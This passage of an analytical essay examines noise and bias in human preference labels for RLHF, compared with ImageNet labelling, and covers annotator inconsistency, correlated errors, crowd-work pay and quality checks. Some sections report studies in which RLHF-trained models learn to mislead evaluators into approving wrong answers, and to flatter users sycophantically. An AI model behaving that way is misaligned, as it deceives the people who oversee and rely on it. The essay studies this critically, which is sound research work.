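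For those three pairs, 71% of the 281 comparisons showed a difference of 15 points or less, and 17% showed a difference of more than 30. The two largest sources of inconsistency were a pair about finding security flaws in an app and a pair about overriding safety systems in a nuclear reactor. One annotator rated one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0. A pair of harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs produced large differences in only 5% of comparisons.

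Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that people construct their judgments from surface wording. For the reactor pair, that interpretation assumes the two requests are equivalent. One asks how to increase reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the other how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdowns. An engineer would probably see little difference, but a layperson may find "power output" less alarming. On average the annotators rated the power-output version 15 points lower, so many of them seem to have read the difference the same way. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, which Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

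Their results show that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 17 of 150 requests, or 11.3%, although they report 18.6%. They repeatedly drew five annotators at random and counted a request as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. They compared the results for three pools: everyone, the more consistent half and the less consistent half. Using only the less consistent half changed the verdict on 11 requests. The 18.6% appears to add these 11 to the 17, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

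Ghafouri and colleagues also define "consistent" in an unusual way. Because they had no repeated requests to compare, they measured how much each person's ratings varied among requests on the same theme, such as child harm or privacy, and divided this by how much they varied among randomly chosen requests. Someone who rates everything about children 90 and everything about money 20 would be perfectly consistent by this measure, while someone who reads each request carefully, and rates a harmless question about children 5 and a dangerous one 100, would score badly. People who judge by topic therefore score better, even though Li and colleagues wrote the requests to range from benign to clearly harmful.

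The more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency makes the combined verdict more permissive, but it could equally be that people who distinguish between requests find fewer of them harmful. The size of the effect also partly reflects the choice of requests, because Li and colleagues drew 64% of them from the middle three of eleven harm levels. For a borderline request, a modest change in the average rating is enough to move the majority across 50.

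The simulation shows that the choice of annotators can change a verdict on disputed requests when only five people vote, but it can't establish which verdict is correct or whether the people removed had real opinions.

### What happens when people choose again

The most direct test is to show people the same two answers again later and see whether they make the same choice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small experiment of this kind, on how a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user. Participants said which of two answers they would rather receive, and whether it was much or slightly better. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, and they preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons.

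This rate is what we would expect if everyone had a clear preference but made independent errors 20% of the time when recording it. The participants agreed with their own earlier answers about as often as two different people usually agree with each other.

When participants had at first called an answer only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases (59%), compared with 34 of 46 (74%) for the other comparisons. The researchers then tested their models only on strong preferences. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been to a tie rather than to the other answer. With only 75 comparisons, the overall rate of 68% has a margin of error of at least 11 points either way.

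Other repeated judgments have been more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, and some pairs came up again after a long delay with the responses in reverse order. Individual annotators were highly consistent, but different annotators agreed only weakly about overall similarity (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.373). They agreed much better about similarity of form (0.606) than of meaning (0.329). The annotators seem to have had settled but differing ideas of what "similar" means. The task didn't involve preferences, but it shows that low agreement between people doesn't have to mean that individuals answer at random.

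Sorting items into defined categories is closer to what ImageNet's workers did. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person labelled news articles by topic, then labelled them again later under the same instructions without seeing the first labels. The two rounds agreed with an alpha of about 0.80. By comparison, 68% agreement on a balanced two-way choice is about 0.36 after correcting for chance. One would expect this gap if written definitions make judgments more stable, but one annotator and ten participants are too few to establish that they do.

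*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) suggests a way to check an annotator's consistency without repeating any comparisons. An annotator might prefer the first of three sentences to the second, and the second to the third, because of their grammar, but then prefer the third to the first because it reads more fluently. These choices form a circle, which shows that the annotator's criteria changed. The check only works if annotators compare items in separate pairs. The contractors who worked on InstructGPT ranked up to nine outputs at once, and a ranking can't contain a circle even if the annotator's criteria kept changing.

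### Whether a better noise model would be enough

Ghafouri and colleagues address the objection that inconsistent answers may just reflect inattention. They reply that the PluriHarms data exclude people who failed attention checks, and that the remaining annotators rated unambiguous requests sensibly. This makes widespread carelessness unlikely, but a person can pass an attention check and still skim a later item. They also grant that models trained with RLHF work well in practice, and suggest three possible reasons: the artifacts may be harmless in ordinary use, models may learn the right patterns despite them, or human evaluations may contain the same artifacts as the training data.

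A more technical objection is that statisticians already know how to handle unreliable answers. The Bradley-Terry model assumes one fixed kind of random variation, and a richer model could describe other kinds. Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to this objection but point out that the artifacts are often systematic, because they depend on wording or task design. They think modellers can learn from behavioural science which patterns to look for.

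Zhang and colleagues built one of several such models. It gives each response an average score and a variance, which is larger when people are likely to disagree about the response. To train the model, they treated the difference between two scores as a random quantity. A difference of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything above 1.5 as a significant one. The model learns to match the proportions of annotators who gave each answer.

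The researchers tested whether a model could tell a pair of responses on which annotators significantly diverged from one on which they agreed. In MultiPref, a standard Bradley-Terry model picked out the divergent pair only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The new model did so 62% of the time and predicted individual preferences just as well. On HelpSteer2, a related model that predicts how many annotators will give each of five ratings reached 65%. Richer models therefore detect some disagreement, though not very reliably.

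*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes another model that assigns a probability to every rating a response might get. Suppose half of all ratings for a joke are 9 and half are 1, while every rating for a second joke is 5. Each joke would win half of the comparisons between them, so a Bradley-Terry model would give them the same score. The paper's model can show that only the first joke is divisive.

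These models can't determine from such data why the ratings differ. The first joke's ratings would look the same whether half the annotators loved it and half hated it, or every annotator gave it a 9 on some days and a 1 on others. Offering people different kinds of humour would help only in the first case. Distinguishing the two cases requires asking the same people more than once, and a more flexible formula can't substitute for that.

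Fang and colleagues prove a related limit, that pairwise choices can't determine the absolute size of the variances in response scores. If two responses have average scores of 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that people prefer the better one 76% of the time. Doubling the averages and standard deviations leaves that prediction unchanged. They also show that two extra labels per response are enough to fix the scale, one for whether its quality is above a low threshold and one for whether it is above a high threshold.

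For some purposes, only the average preference matters. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's preferences about where to place advertisements in chatbot answers. The researchers repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated the preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates matched closely, with a reliability of 0.975 when the advertisements were labelled and 0.966 when they were not. This is good evidence that standard aggregation can find a general tendency, such as a dislike of certain placements, even if many individual answers are unstable. Aggregation doesn't help when only one person has judged a pair of answers, and a reproducible average may still combine groups who want opposite things.

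Repeating questions would not cost much. In an example by Ghafouri and colleagues, a project pays $5,000 for 10,000 annotations. Repeating 5% of them adds 500 annotations, which cost $250. The repeats would identify annotators whose answers are close to random, though they wouldn't show whether those annotators lacked opinions or formed new ones each time.

### Keeping disagreement or settling it

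Some researchers think that developers should keep disagreement in the data because it reflects what different people want, a position known as pluralistic alignment. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) sets out the position. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al.) gave it a technical form by proposing reward models that output a mean and a variance, an idea that Zhang and colleagues later refined. If some users want a short answer and others a long one, a single score for each answer favours the preference with more votes. A pluralist developer might instead train different reward models for different users, or have the chatbot present several views when a question is contested.

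Li and colleagues apply this view to harm ratings. They found that annotators with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal annotators tended to give lower ones. These patterns are hard to explain as random noise, but they are weak. Personal traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits, compared with 27% for features of the requests. Li and colleagues note that most of the variation was bound to come from the requests because they chose ones that differed widely in harm. Safety models also predicted ratings better when the researchers adapted them to individual annotators. This suggests that each person judges in a consistent way, although some of the improvement could come from learning that some people give higher numbers than others.

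Ghafouri and colleagues don't dispute that people have different values, but they argue that personalisation makes sense only for someone with a stable preference. A reward model adapted to the person who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 would learn a preference that doesn't exist.

Developers can also avoid the question of whose preference counts by deciding what the model should do. Zhang and colleagues mention policies such as refusing a request if any user thinks the model should refuse, or asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Annotators then apply the policy, and a label that breaks it is an error even if it reflects the annotator's taste. In the pet example, a policy against recommending physical punishment would make one of the two replies correct, regardless of how annotators voted.

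A guideline only works if annotators read it the same way, and they can interpret words like "helpful" and "harmless" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend concrete examples, separate questions about whether an answer is accurate, complete and clearly written, and explicit priorities among these qualities. Even a detailed guideline will rarely determine which of two nonsense poems is better. It also makes the labels a measure of how well annotators apply the developer's policy, and no error rate can show whether users would want that policy.

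Evaluations that require a winner for every pair can penalise a model for following such a policy. Zhang and colleagues tested a language model as an automatic judge on pairs where one response complied with a request, the other refused and human annotators disagreed. The judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in the WildBench benchmark. In 21 of these, the dispute was about whether to comply, and the benchmark's automatic judge scored the complying response higher every time. Models that asked for clarification of an ambiguous request lost in five cases out of six. The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from general tests of ability, so that a model doesn't lose points for a defensible choice.

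### The comparison with ambiguous photographs

ImageNet has disputed questions too. About a third of its validation images show objects from several categories, and for categories such as "tiger cat" the right label depends on the definition. Like a photograph of a helmet and a uniform, the request to pretend to be a database server gets different answers because the question doesn't say what people should focus on. In both cases, a clearer question would remove much of the disagreement. ImageNet's auditors asked for the main object, and a developer could tell annotators to assume that the user wants a working imitation.

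The comparison with ImageNet is weaker when annotators differ in taste. An auditor can record that a photograph shows both a helmet and a uniform, and everyone who named either was right. But "A is better" and "B is better" contradict each other unless each statement specifies for whom. Recording a tie doesn't solve this, because a tie means the two answers are about equally good, which both annotators may reject. The closest equivalent to a list of valid labels would be a record of which users or purposes each answer suits, which ordinary preference datasets have no field for.

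The two cases also differ when annotators have no view. ImageNet's workers often didn't know which breed of terrier they were looking at and clicked "yes" anyway, much as someone with no preference between two greetings might score them at random. An expert could later correct the terrier label because the dog had a breed, but no expert can supply a preference that the annotator doesn't have. The greeting label could become right or wrong only if a developer decided how the model should greet people.

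## Errors that annotators share

Majority voting removes mistakes that annotators make independently. But when something about an item misleads one annotator, it will probably mislead the next two as well, and the majority will choose the wrong label.

### What a correlated vote is worth

The overlap between annotators' errors can be expressed as a correlation. Score an annotator 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and call the variance of that score $v$. If errors are independent, the average score of $n$ annotators has variance $v/n$, which shrinks towards zero as more people vote. If the scores of two annotators have an average correlation of $c$, the variance is instead

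$$\frac{v}{n}\left[1+(n-1)c\right]$$

because each annotator's errors overlap with those of the $n-1$ others. An average of $m$ independent votes would have variance $v/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

At a correlation of $c = 0.3$, five votes are equivalent to 5/2.2, or about 2.3, independent votes, and ten are equivalent to about 2.7. Adding more voters never raises this number above $1/c$, or about 3.3.

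Even this overstates the benefit of voting when most people get an item wrong. Suppose annotators are wrong 5% of the time on four pairs out of five, but 60% of the time on the fifth, perhaps because the worse answer is better written. Each person's overall error rate is 16%, and the correlation between two people's errors is 0.36. The table compares the majority vote's error rate in this case with its error rate when annotators are also wrong 16% of the time, but independently.

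| Voters | Independent errors | One pair in five is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 7% | 13.5% |
| 5 | 3% | 13.7% |
| 25 | Under 0.1% | 17% |
| Very many | 0% | 20% |

Adding voters removes the scattered mistakes on the easy pairs but makes the wrong answer more certain on the misleading ones, so a large crowd does worse than one person. Yet two annotators in the right-hand column agree 83% of the time, compared with 73% in the middle column, so a researcher who used agreement to choose between the groups would pick the one whose votes are less accurate.

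Real correlations can be higher than this. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had students judge within ten minutes whether a computer program was correct, and compared their verdicts with the results of full sets of tests. The students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another, but only 0.49 with the test results. If the students' errors had been independent, their verdicts would have correlated only because they tracked the truth, and the correlation between two students would have been about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. After controlling for the test results, the correlation between students is about 0.51. At that level, a group of students of any size provides no more information than about two students with independent errors.

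The students' testing habits suggest why. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. Nearly all of them would miss a bug that appears only with large numbers.

Unstable answers can still skew in one direction. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the less consistent annotators gave lower scores.

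### Length and formatting

People tend to like longer answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers rate 900 texts, most of them written by language models, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings rose with length up to the point where the texts became repetitive. A longer answer may contain more of what the reader needs, so this preference isn't necessarily a mistake.

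In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a newer method to look for such preferences in seven preference datasets without deciding in advance what they might be. They represent the two responses in each comparison as lists of numbers, subtract one list from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that expresses each difference in terms of a few recurring features. A language model then describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning when length stays the same. These features account for about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over chance.

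One of the datasets comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Headings, lists and bold type raised a response's win rate there by 19 percentage points. In another dataset, Community Alignment, which collects judgments from people in five countries, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points.

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers before the analysis, so these figures measure taste. They estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, which explains how format can be both a strong general preference and, as Zhang and colleagues found in other datasets, a common reason for disagreement. Voting makes the minority less visible. If everyone chose by format alone and 82% preferred lists, a majority vote among three annotators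 would favor the list 91% of the time.

A shared preference for lists leads to shared errors when annotators let it outweigh a criterion that the instructions rank higher. For example, an annotator might choose a tidy list that gives the wrong dose over a plain paragraph that gives the right one, and others who like lists may well make the same mistake.

### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if they knew it very well. Crowd workers then checked the answers for several kinds of error, including false statements. The researchers checked 300 answers themselves, covering these styles, ordinary answers, and two further styles with simple or complex language. After they excluded refusals, the share of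 answers with factual errors was as follows:

| Instruction to the model | Found by crowd workers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the crowd workers flagged was real, they caught only about a fifth of the errors in ordinary answers and less than a tenth of those in assertive ones. These figures already combine several workers' judgments of each answer, so voting did not solve the problem. It may have made it worse, because the others outvote a lone worker who spots a false date.

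The researchers' figures come from roughly 60 answers per style, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could easily be chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing for. But neither the small sample nor that knowledge explains the much larger gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. The cautious answers probably did contain fewer errors, because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

Part of the cause may be that people form a general impression of an answer and let it influence their other judgements. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer to a different question. The workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, although being off-topic didn't make its facts less accurate. A confident answer probably makes a good impression, which leads workers to report fewer errors.

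These experiments used models from 2023. The more recent analysis by Movva and colleagues shows that the preference for confidence depends on who is judging and what they are asked to discuss. In HH-RLHF, the public collection of comparisons from Anthropic's crowd workers, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. On Reddit, a definitive answer raised the win rate by 8 points. In PRISM, where people discussed contested subjects such as abortion, asserting a definite opinion lowered it by 8 points. The researchers didn't check whether the confident answers were true, so their figures can't show how often the preference leads to a wrong label.

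### Agreement with the user

A model that tells users what they want to hear is called sycophantic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the origin of sycophancy in 15,000 pairs of responses from the HH-RLHF dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs, and then predicted people's choices from these features. The predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as those of a large reward model trained on the same dataset. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

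A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowd workers compared a response that convincingly endorsed the misconception with one that corrected it and explained why. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They weren't the users who held the misconception, so those who preferred the false answer did so because it persuaded them, not because it flattered them.

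The experiment was a hard test because the workers had no internet access and the researchers chose each false response as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. It shows that several people can believe the same well-written falsehood, but not how often ordinary model outputs have this effect.

Because agreeing with a user is often right, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated cases where the user's claim was valid from cases where it wasn't. They used a language model to grade how strongly each response agreed with the user, after checking that its verdicts matched human experts' about 92% of the time. They then calculated the gap between the responses annotators preferred and the ones annotators rejected, which is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more with the user minus the share in which it agreed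 less.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

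In HH-RLHF, annotators preferred agreement much more strongly when the user made a valid factual claim than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Sharma and colleagues used the same dataset, so some of the sycophancy they detected was probably agreement with users who were right. The Chatbot Arena results are more concerning. Visitors there judge answers to their own questions, and they preferred agreement most strongly when they were wrong about morals or relationships.

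Even correct labels can teach a model to agree too readily. If most users in a dataset are right, annotators will correctly prefer responses that agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that the model may then learn to associate agreement itself with reward. Movva and colleagues found a similar risk in Community Alignment, where emphasising sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. The examples suggest that annotators marked these responses down because sustainability was irrelevant to the question, but a reward model might learn to penalise the topic even where it is relevant. Collecting more votes wouldn't reveal either problem, because the labels are correct.

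### Outputs that change in response to their judges

ImageNet has shared errors too, because several workers in a row would often approve whichever terrier breed the search query named. In RLHF, shared errors can also affect later outputs, because training makes high-scoring outputs more common. An output that misleads the judges is likely to be followed by more of the same kind, whereas mislabelling a photograph doesn't change the photographs in the next batch.

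In the earlier example, one pair in five was misleading. Suppose training raises this to one in two. The annotators still judge each kind of pair as well as before, but their overall error rate doubles to about 33%, and a majority vote of five annotators is wrong 34% of the time. An error rate measured on one model's outputs may therefore underestimate the error rate on the outputs of the model trained on those labels.

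Wen and colleagues tried to measure this effect directly. Evaluators judged computer programs and answers to questions about long passages, produced by models before and after RLHF. They approved more outputs from the models after RLHF, although those models were hardly any more accurate. Depending on the set-up, evaluators approved 30% to 47% of the wrong outputs from models before RLHF and 48% to 70% of those from models after it. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors when judging the models after RLHF, so a few easily misled people can't explain the result. Some of the wrong programs passed every test that evaluators wrote for them.

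In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original paper's training code. The model had to answer questions about a passage, but the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained the answer. The reward model never saw the passage. Since neither model could tell which answer was correct, training could only make the answers sound more convincing.

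Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three set-ups with the full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators. They accept that training on human approval can encourage models to mislead people, and note that optimising for user feedback has already caused this in deployed systems. But they doubt that the original experiment shows how large the effect normally is.

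The programming result has a different limitation. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests because this resembled what their evaluators did. The experiment shows what can happen when the reward and the evaluators miss the same errors, but the researchers built that overlap into the reward.

Evidence from commercial models is similar but weaker. Sharma and colleagues found that two forms of sycophancy, praising work the user liked and repeating the user's mistakes, increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning. But the model was already sycophantic when this training began, and picking the highest-scoring of several answers from another model reduced some forms of sycophancy. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally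 good. The models differed in many other ways, so RLHF may not be the cause.

### What guidelines and corrections can do

Developers can try to reduce these biases with better instructions, fact-checking tools, or corrections for length and style. The near-zero gap in Community Alignment suggests that the way judgments are collected matters. Many of its paired responses agreed with the user equally, but even without these ties, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in only 52% of comparisons, against 59% in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The datasets also differ in their users, questions and responses, so instructions alone can't explain the difference.

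When Hosking and colleagues had annotators work through a checklist of specific errors before giving an overall score, the scores reflected those errors more closely than scores from a separate group without the checklist. Some of this is to be expected, because the same people reported the errors and gave the scores. These workers also had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and still missed most of the false statements, so telling people to check doesn't ensure that they do it or that they find the right page.

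More reliable checks may help more. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for answers that were correct, rather than answers that only looked correct, the models' wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This method requires an answer key or a full set of tests, and developers need human judgment least on tasks that have these.

Correcting for length alone leaves other biases in place. Movva and colleagues found the 19-point advantage for headings and lists in Chatbot Arena after adjusting for length. *SteerRM* (2026) describes a way to correct for formatting inside an existing reward model. The method compares responses that differ in style, finds the internal features that react to the difference, and suppresses them when the model scores an answer.

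The clearest evidence that a correction can work comes from safety. Chatbot Arena's visitors strongly disliked refusals, often choosing an answer with harmful content over one that declined to provide it. Movva and colleagues found the pairs where this pattern was strongest and reversed up to 1,000 of the labels. A reward model trained on the original data chose the right response to safety questions 8.9% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model trained on the corrected data reached 46.2%, and performance on other subjects barely changed.

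A shared error can be easier to correct than random slips, because a single rule can reverse many labels. But somebody has to notice the error and decide what the right answer is. Here, the visitors had voted for the answers they wanted, and the researchers decided that the model should refuse.

Automatic filters are less suited to finding errors that annotators share. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the approach that Northcutt and colleagues had applied to ImageNet and flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF as possibly wrong. They propose a training method that leaves out labels that conflict with those of similar examples. This can remove isolated mistakes, but if most annotators favour confident answers, it may also remove the correct label from the one person who noticed that a confident answer was false.

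## Pay by the task, anonymity and monitoring

An annotator who suspects that a confident-sounding answer is false has to look something up. At a fixed price per task, the annotator earns nothing extra for that time, and the requester usually can't tell whether the annotator spent it. ImageNet's workers had the same terms, but they needed only about a second per picture and had little to look up. These terms could therefore matter more for preference labels than they did for photo labels.

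### What "unmonitored" meant for ImageNet

Nobody trained ImageNet's workers or supervised them individually. The researchers knew each worker only by an identifier, and a worker could leave after a single task. But the researchers checked the results by comparing votes. A careless vote mostly cost the researchers money, because they had to pay more workers to vote on an image when the votes were split.

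For *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023), Han, Choe and colleagues repeated the labelling of the contest's training images on Mechanical Turk in December 2021 and published the terms they offered. A task had ten pages, each with 48 pictures and one category, and paid $1.50, or about a third of a cent per picture. The median task took nine minutes, which works out at $10 an hour. Workers had to live in the United States and have an approval rate of at least 90%.

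Each task mixed pictures already in ImageNet with new search results, so the researchers had a rough answer key. They rejected a task if the worker selected fewer than a third of the ImageNet pictures, selected fewer than 30 of the 480 pictures in total, or left more than one page unfinished. They rejected 7.8% of the 14,681 submitted tasks, mostly or entirely for reasons like these.

These rules catch people who click too little. Someone who ticked all 480 pictures would have passed, but skipping pages takes less effort, so the rules catch the shortcut a hurried worker is likely to take. They also left plenty of room for honest disagreement, since workers selected only 71.8% of the ImageNet pictures in the first round. In a preference task, the shortcut is to click either answer without reading both, and the resulting label looks just like a careful one.

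### What a price per piece rewards

Paying for output instead of time is much older than the internet. *Examining Crowd Work and Gig Work Through The Historical Lens of Piecework* (Alkhatib, Bernstein and Levi, 2017) describes how the 19th-century astronomer George Airy split the calculation of navigation tables into steps that young men with basic algebra could do. Airy sent out the work by post and paid for each piece. Two people did every calculation and a third compared their answers, which is close to how ImageNet checked its labels.

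Piecework later spread through farming, textiles and engineering. Between 1938 and 1942, the share of metalworkers paid by the piece rose from 11% to 60%, but by 1961 it had fallen to 8%. Historians give several reasons for the decline, including the move of factories to other countries, better ways of rewarding teams, and the difficulty of judging the quality of complicated work. When quality is harder to measure than quantity, paying by the piece encourages people to produce more and take less care.

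A company can count preference labels automatically, but it can't easily tell which ones reflect careful reading. Suppose a comparison pays $1. An annotator who spends ten minutes checking both answers earns $6 an hour, and one who skims them for two minutes earns $30. Picture labelling also rewards rushing, but a worker can save only a fraction of a second per picture, and other people's votes will expose many of the mistakes.

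Low pay strengthens the temptation. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, recorded 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers between 2014 and 2017. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The average requester paid over $11 an hour, but the low-paying requesters posted much more of the work.

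Unpaid time explains part of the low figure. Workers searched for tasks, gave up on some of them, and were not paid for work that requesters rejected. Median pay for a stretch of work was $3.18 an hour counting only time on tasks, and $1.77 counting short gaps between tasks as well.

Hara and colleagues collected these data through a browser plug-in that workers chose to install, so the sample may not be typical. The data also cover a period several years after most of ImageNet's labelling. They show how quickly workers had to finish each task to earn a reasonable wage, but not whether badly paid workers made more mistakes, because the plug-in did not record the correct answers.

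### Whether higher pay improves the work

In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) found that Mechanical Turk workers completed more tasks when each one paid more, but did not do them any better. Workers who received more also thought their work was worth more, which may be why the extra money did not make them try harder.

In a later experiment, reported in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) paid 1,000 workers $0.50 each to look for 20 spelling mistakes that the researchers had inserted in an article. Some workers could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that others found, and they caught 1.3 more on average than workers without a bonus. Workers who got the extra $1 unconditionally also found 1.3 more. The conditional bonus was cheaper, because not everybody earned it.

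Ho and colleagues then tried other tasks. Both higher pay and a conditional bonus helped people spot differences between pictures. But bonuses made little or no difference when people transcribed handwriting, which they already did with 95% accuracy, or speech with heavy accents, where accuracy was only 75%. Money seems to improve work only on tasks where more effort improves it. Workers who spent longer on the spelling and picture tasks did better, but extra time had no clear connection with accuracy in transcription.

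The most revealing result came from a promise. Some workers learned that they would receive their basic pay if they found just one mistake, and without a bonus on offer they found 1.5 fewer than workers who heard no such promise. Ho and colleagues conclude that people on Mechanical Turk work partly out of fear that the requester will reject a poor submission. They describe a worker as choosing the quality of work, $q$, that maximises

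$$U(q) = p\,\Pr(\text{base pay}\mid q) + b\,\Pr(\text{bonus}\mid q) - c(q)$$

Here $p$ is the basic pay, $b$ the bonus and $c(q)$ the cost of effort. The probabilities are the worker's own guesses. Raising $p$ gives the worker a reason to be more careful only if they think careless work might go unpaid. This may explain why Mason and Watts got a different result, since the instructions or the ease of a task can determine what work counts as acceptable.

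If annotators giving human feedback know that the company can't tell a careful preference from a careless one, the chance of payment in the same formula hardly depends on $q$. A higher price may then attract more people, or more qualified ones, without making any of them more careful.

Extra effort also helps more with some comparisons than with others. More time may help an annotator find a false date in an answer about a treaty, but it won't reveal which of two nonsense poems is better. Ho and colleagues recommend that requesters run a small pilot and plot time against quality before they pay for a bonus scheme. A company collecting preferences could run such a pilot only on pairs that it can check independently.

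### What workers report about standards and time

Fear of rejection harms workers. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes mass rejections of finished work, suspensions caused by faulty algorithms, and bans for people who shared an internet address with a family member. Kauffman depended on Mechanical Turk as a full-time job and in 2020 became an organiser with Turkopticon, a worker-run advocacy group. This is one person's account, informed by complaints from workers who sought the group's help, so it can't show how common the problems were. But if requesters reject careful work too, workers have less reason to take care.

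*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that workers on Anthropic's early RLHF project told the researchers that one kind of model replied more slowly, so each task took longer for the same pay. The researchers then increased the pay. These workers were a select group whom the researchers had invited to a shared chat channel, partly so that they could raise such problems. An anonymous worker who found the task on a marketplace would more likely have hurried or left.

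### Checks that depend on an answer key

*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) surveys the ways requesters can check work on a marketplace and describes known-answer items as one of the most objective. The requester mixes in questions whose answers are already known and estimates a worker's accuracy from the results. This works well for photographs, since a requester can show the same verified picture of a husky to every worker.

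Known-answer items also work for some comparisons, such as the easy pairs in *HREF*'s qualifying test. But passing such a test doesn't show how carefully an annotator reads two long, similar answers an hour later, and annotators may learn to recognise easy pairs as tests. Attention checks, such as a question that tells people to choose a particular option, have the same limits.

Approval rates are even less informative here. They measure how often earlier requesters accepted a person's work, and a requester who can't judge a preference will probably approve it. Alkhatib and colleagues also note that ratings on crowd work platforms are notoriously inflated.

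Timing can help catch people who click through everything, but it can also mislead. Hara and colleagues found that 61% of workers had at some point held several tasks at once, often to stop others from taking them. The time between accepting and submitting a task can then be much longer than the time spent working on it. Daniel and colleagues report that more detailed records of clicks and mouse movements have predicted quality in some tasks. Even so, a person can scroll slowly through an answer without checking whether it is true.

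When a task has no known answer, annotators are usually checked against someone else's opinion. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the data company Scale AI considerably adapted its usual quality checks to subjective tasks. It mixed benchmark items with the real ones and kept a running estimate of each annotator's reliability. Sometimes it compared annotators' labels with a small number from the researchers, who often disagreed among themselves. The benchmark items became distinguishable from the real ones as training changed the model's outputs.

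Other developers have used agreement to decide whom to hire or keep. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that, for InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers labelled a small set of examples and measured how well each candidate's labels agreed with their own. Some other projects pick out "super raters", often people with high agreement. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes agreement with other annotators and agreement with experts as the two standard criteria, and says the second is used to keep only annotators who agree closely with the experts.

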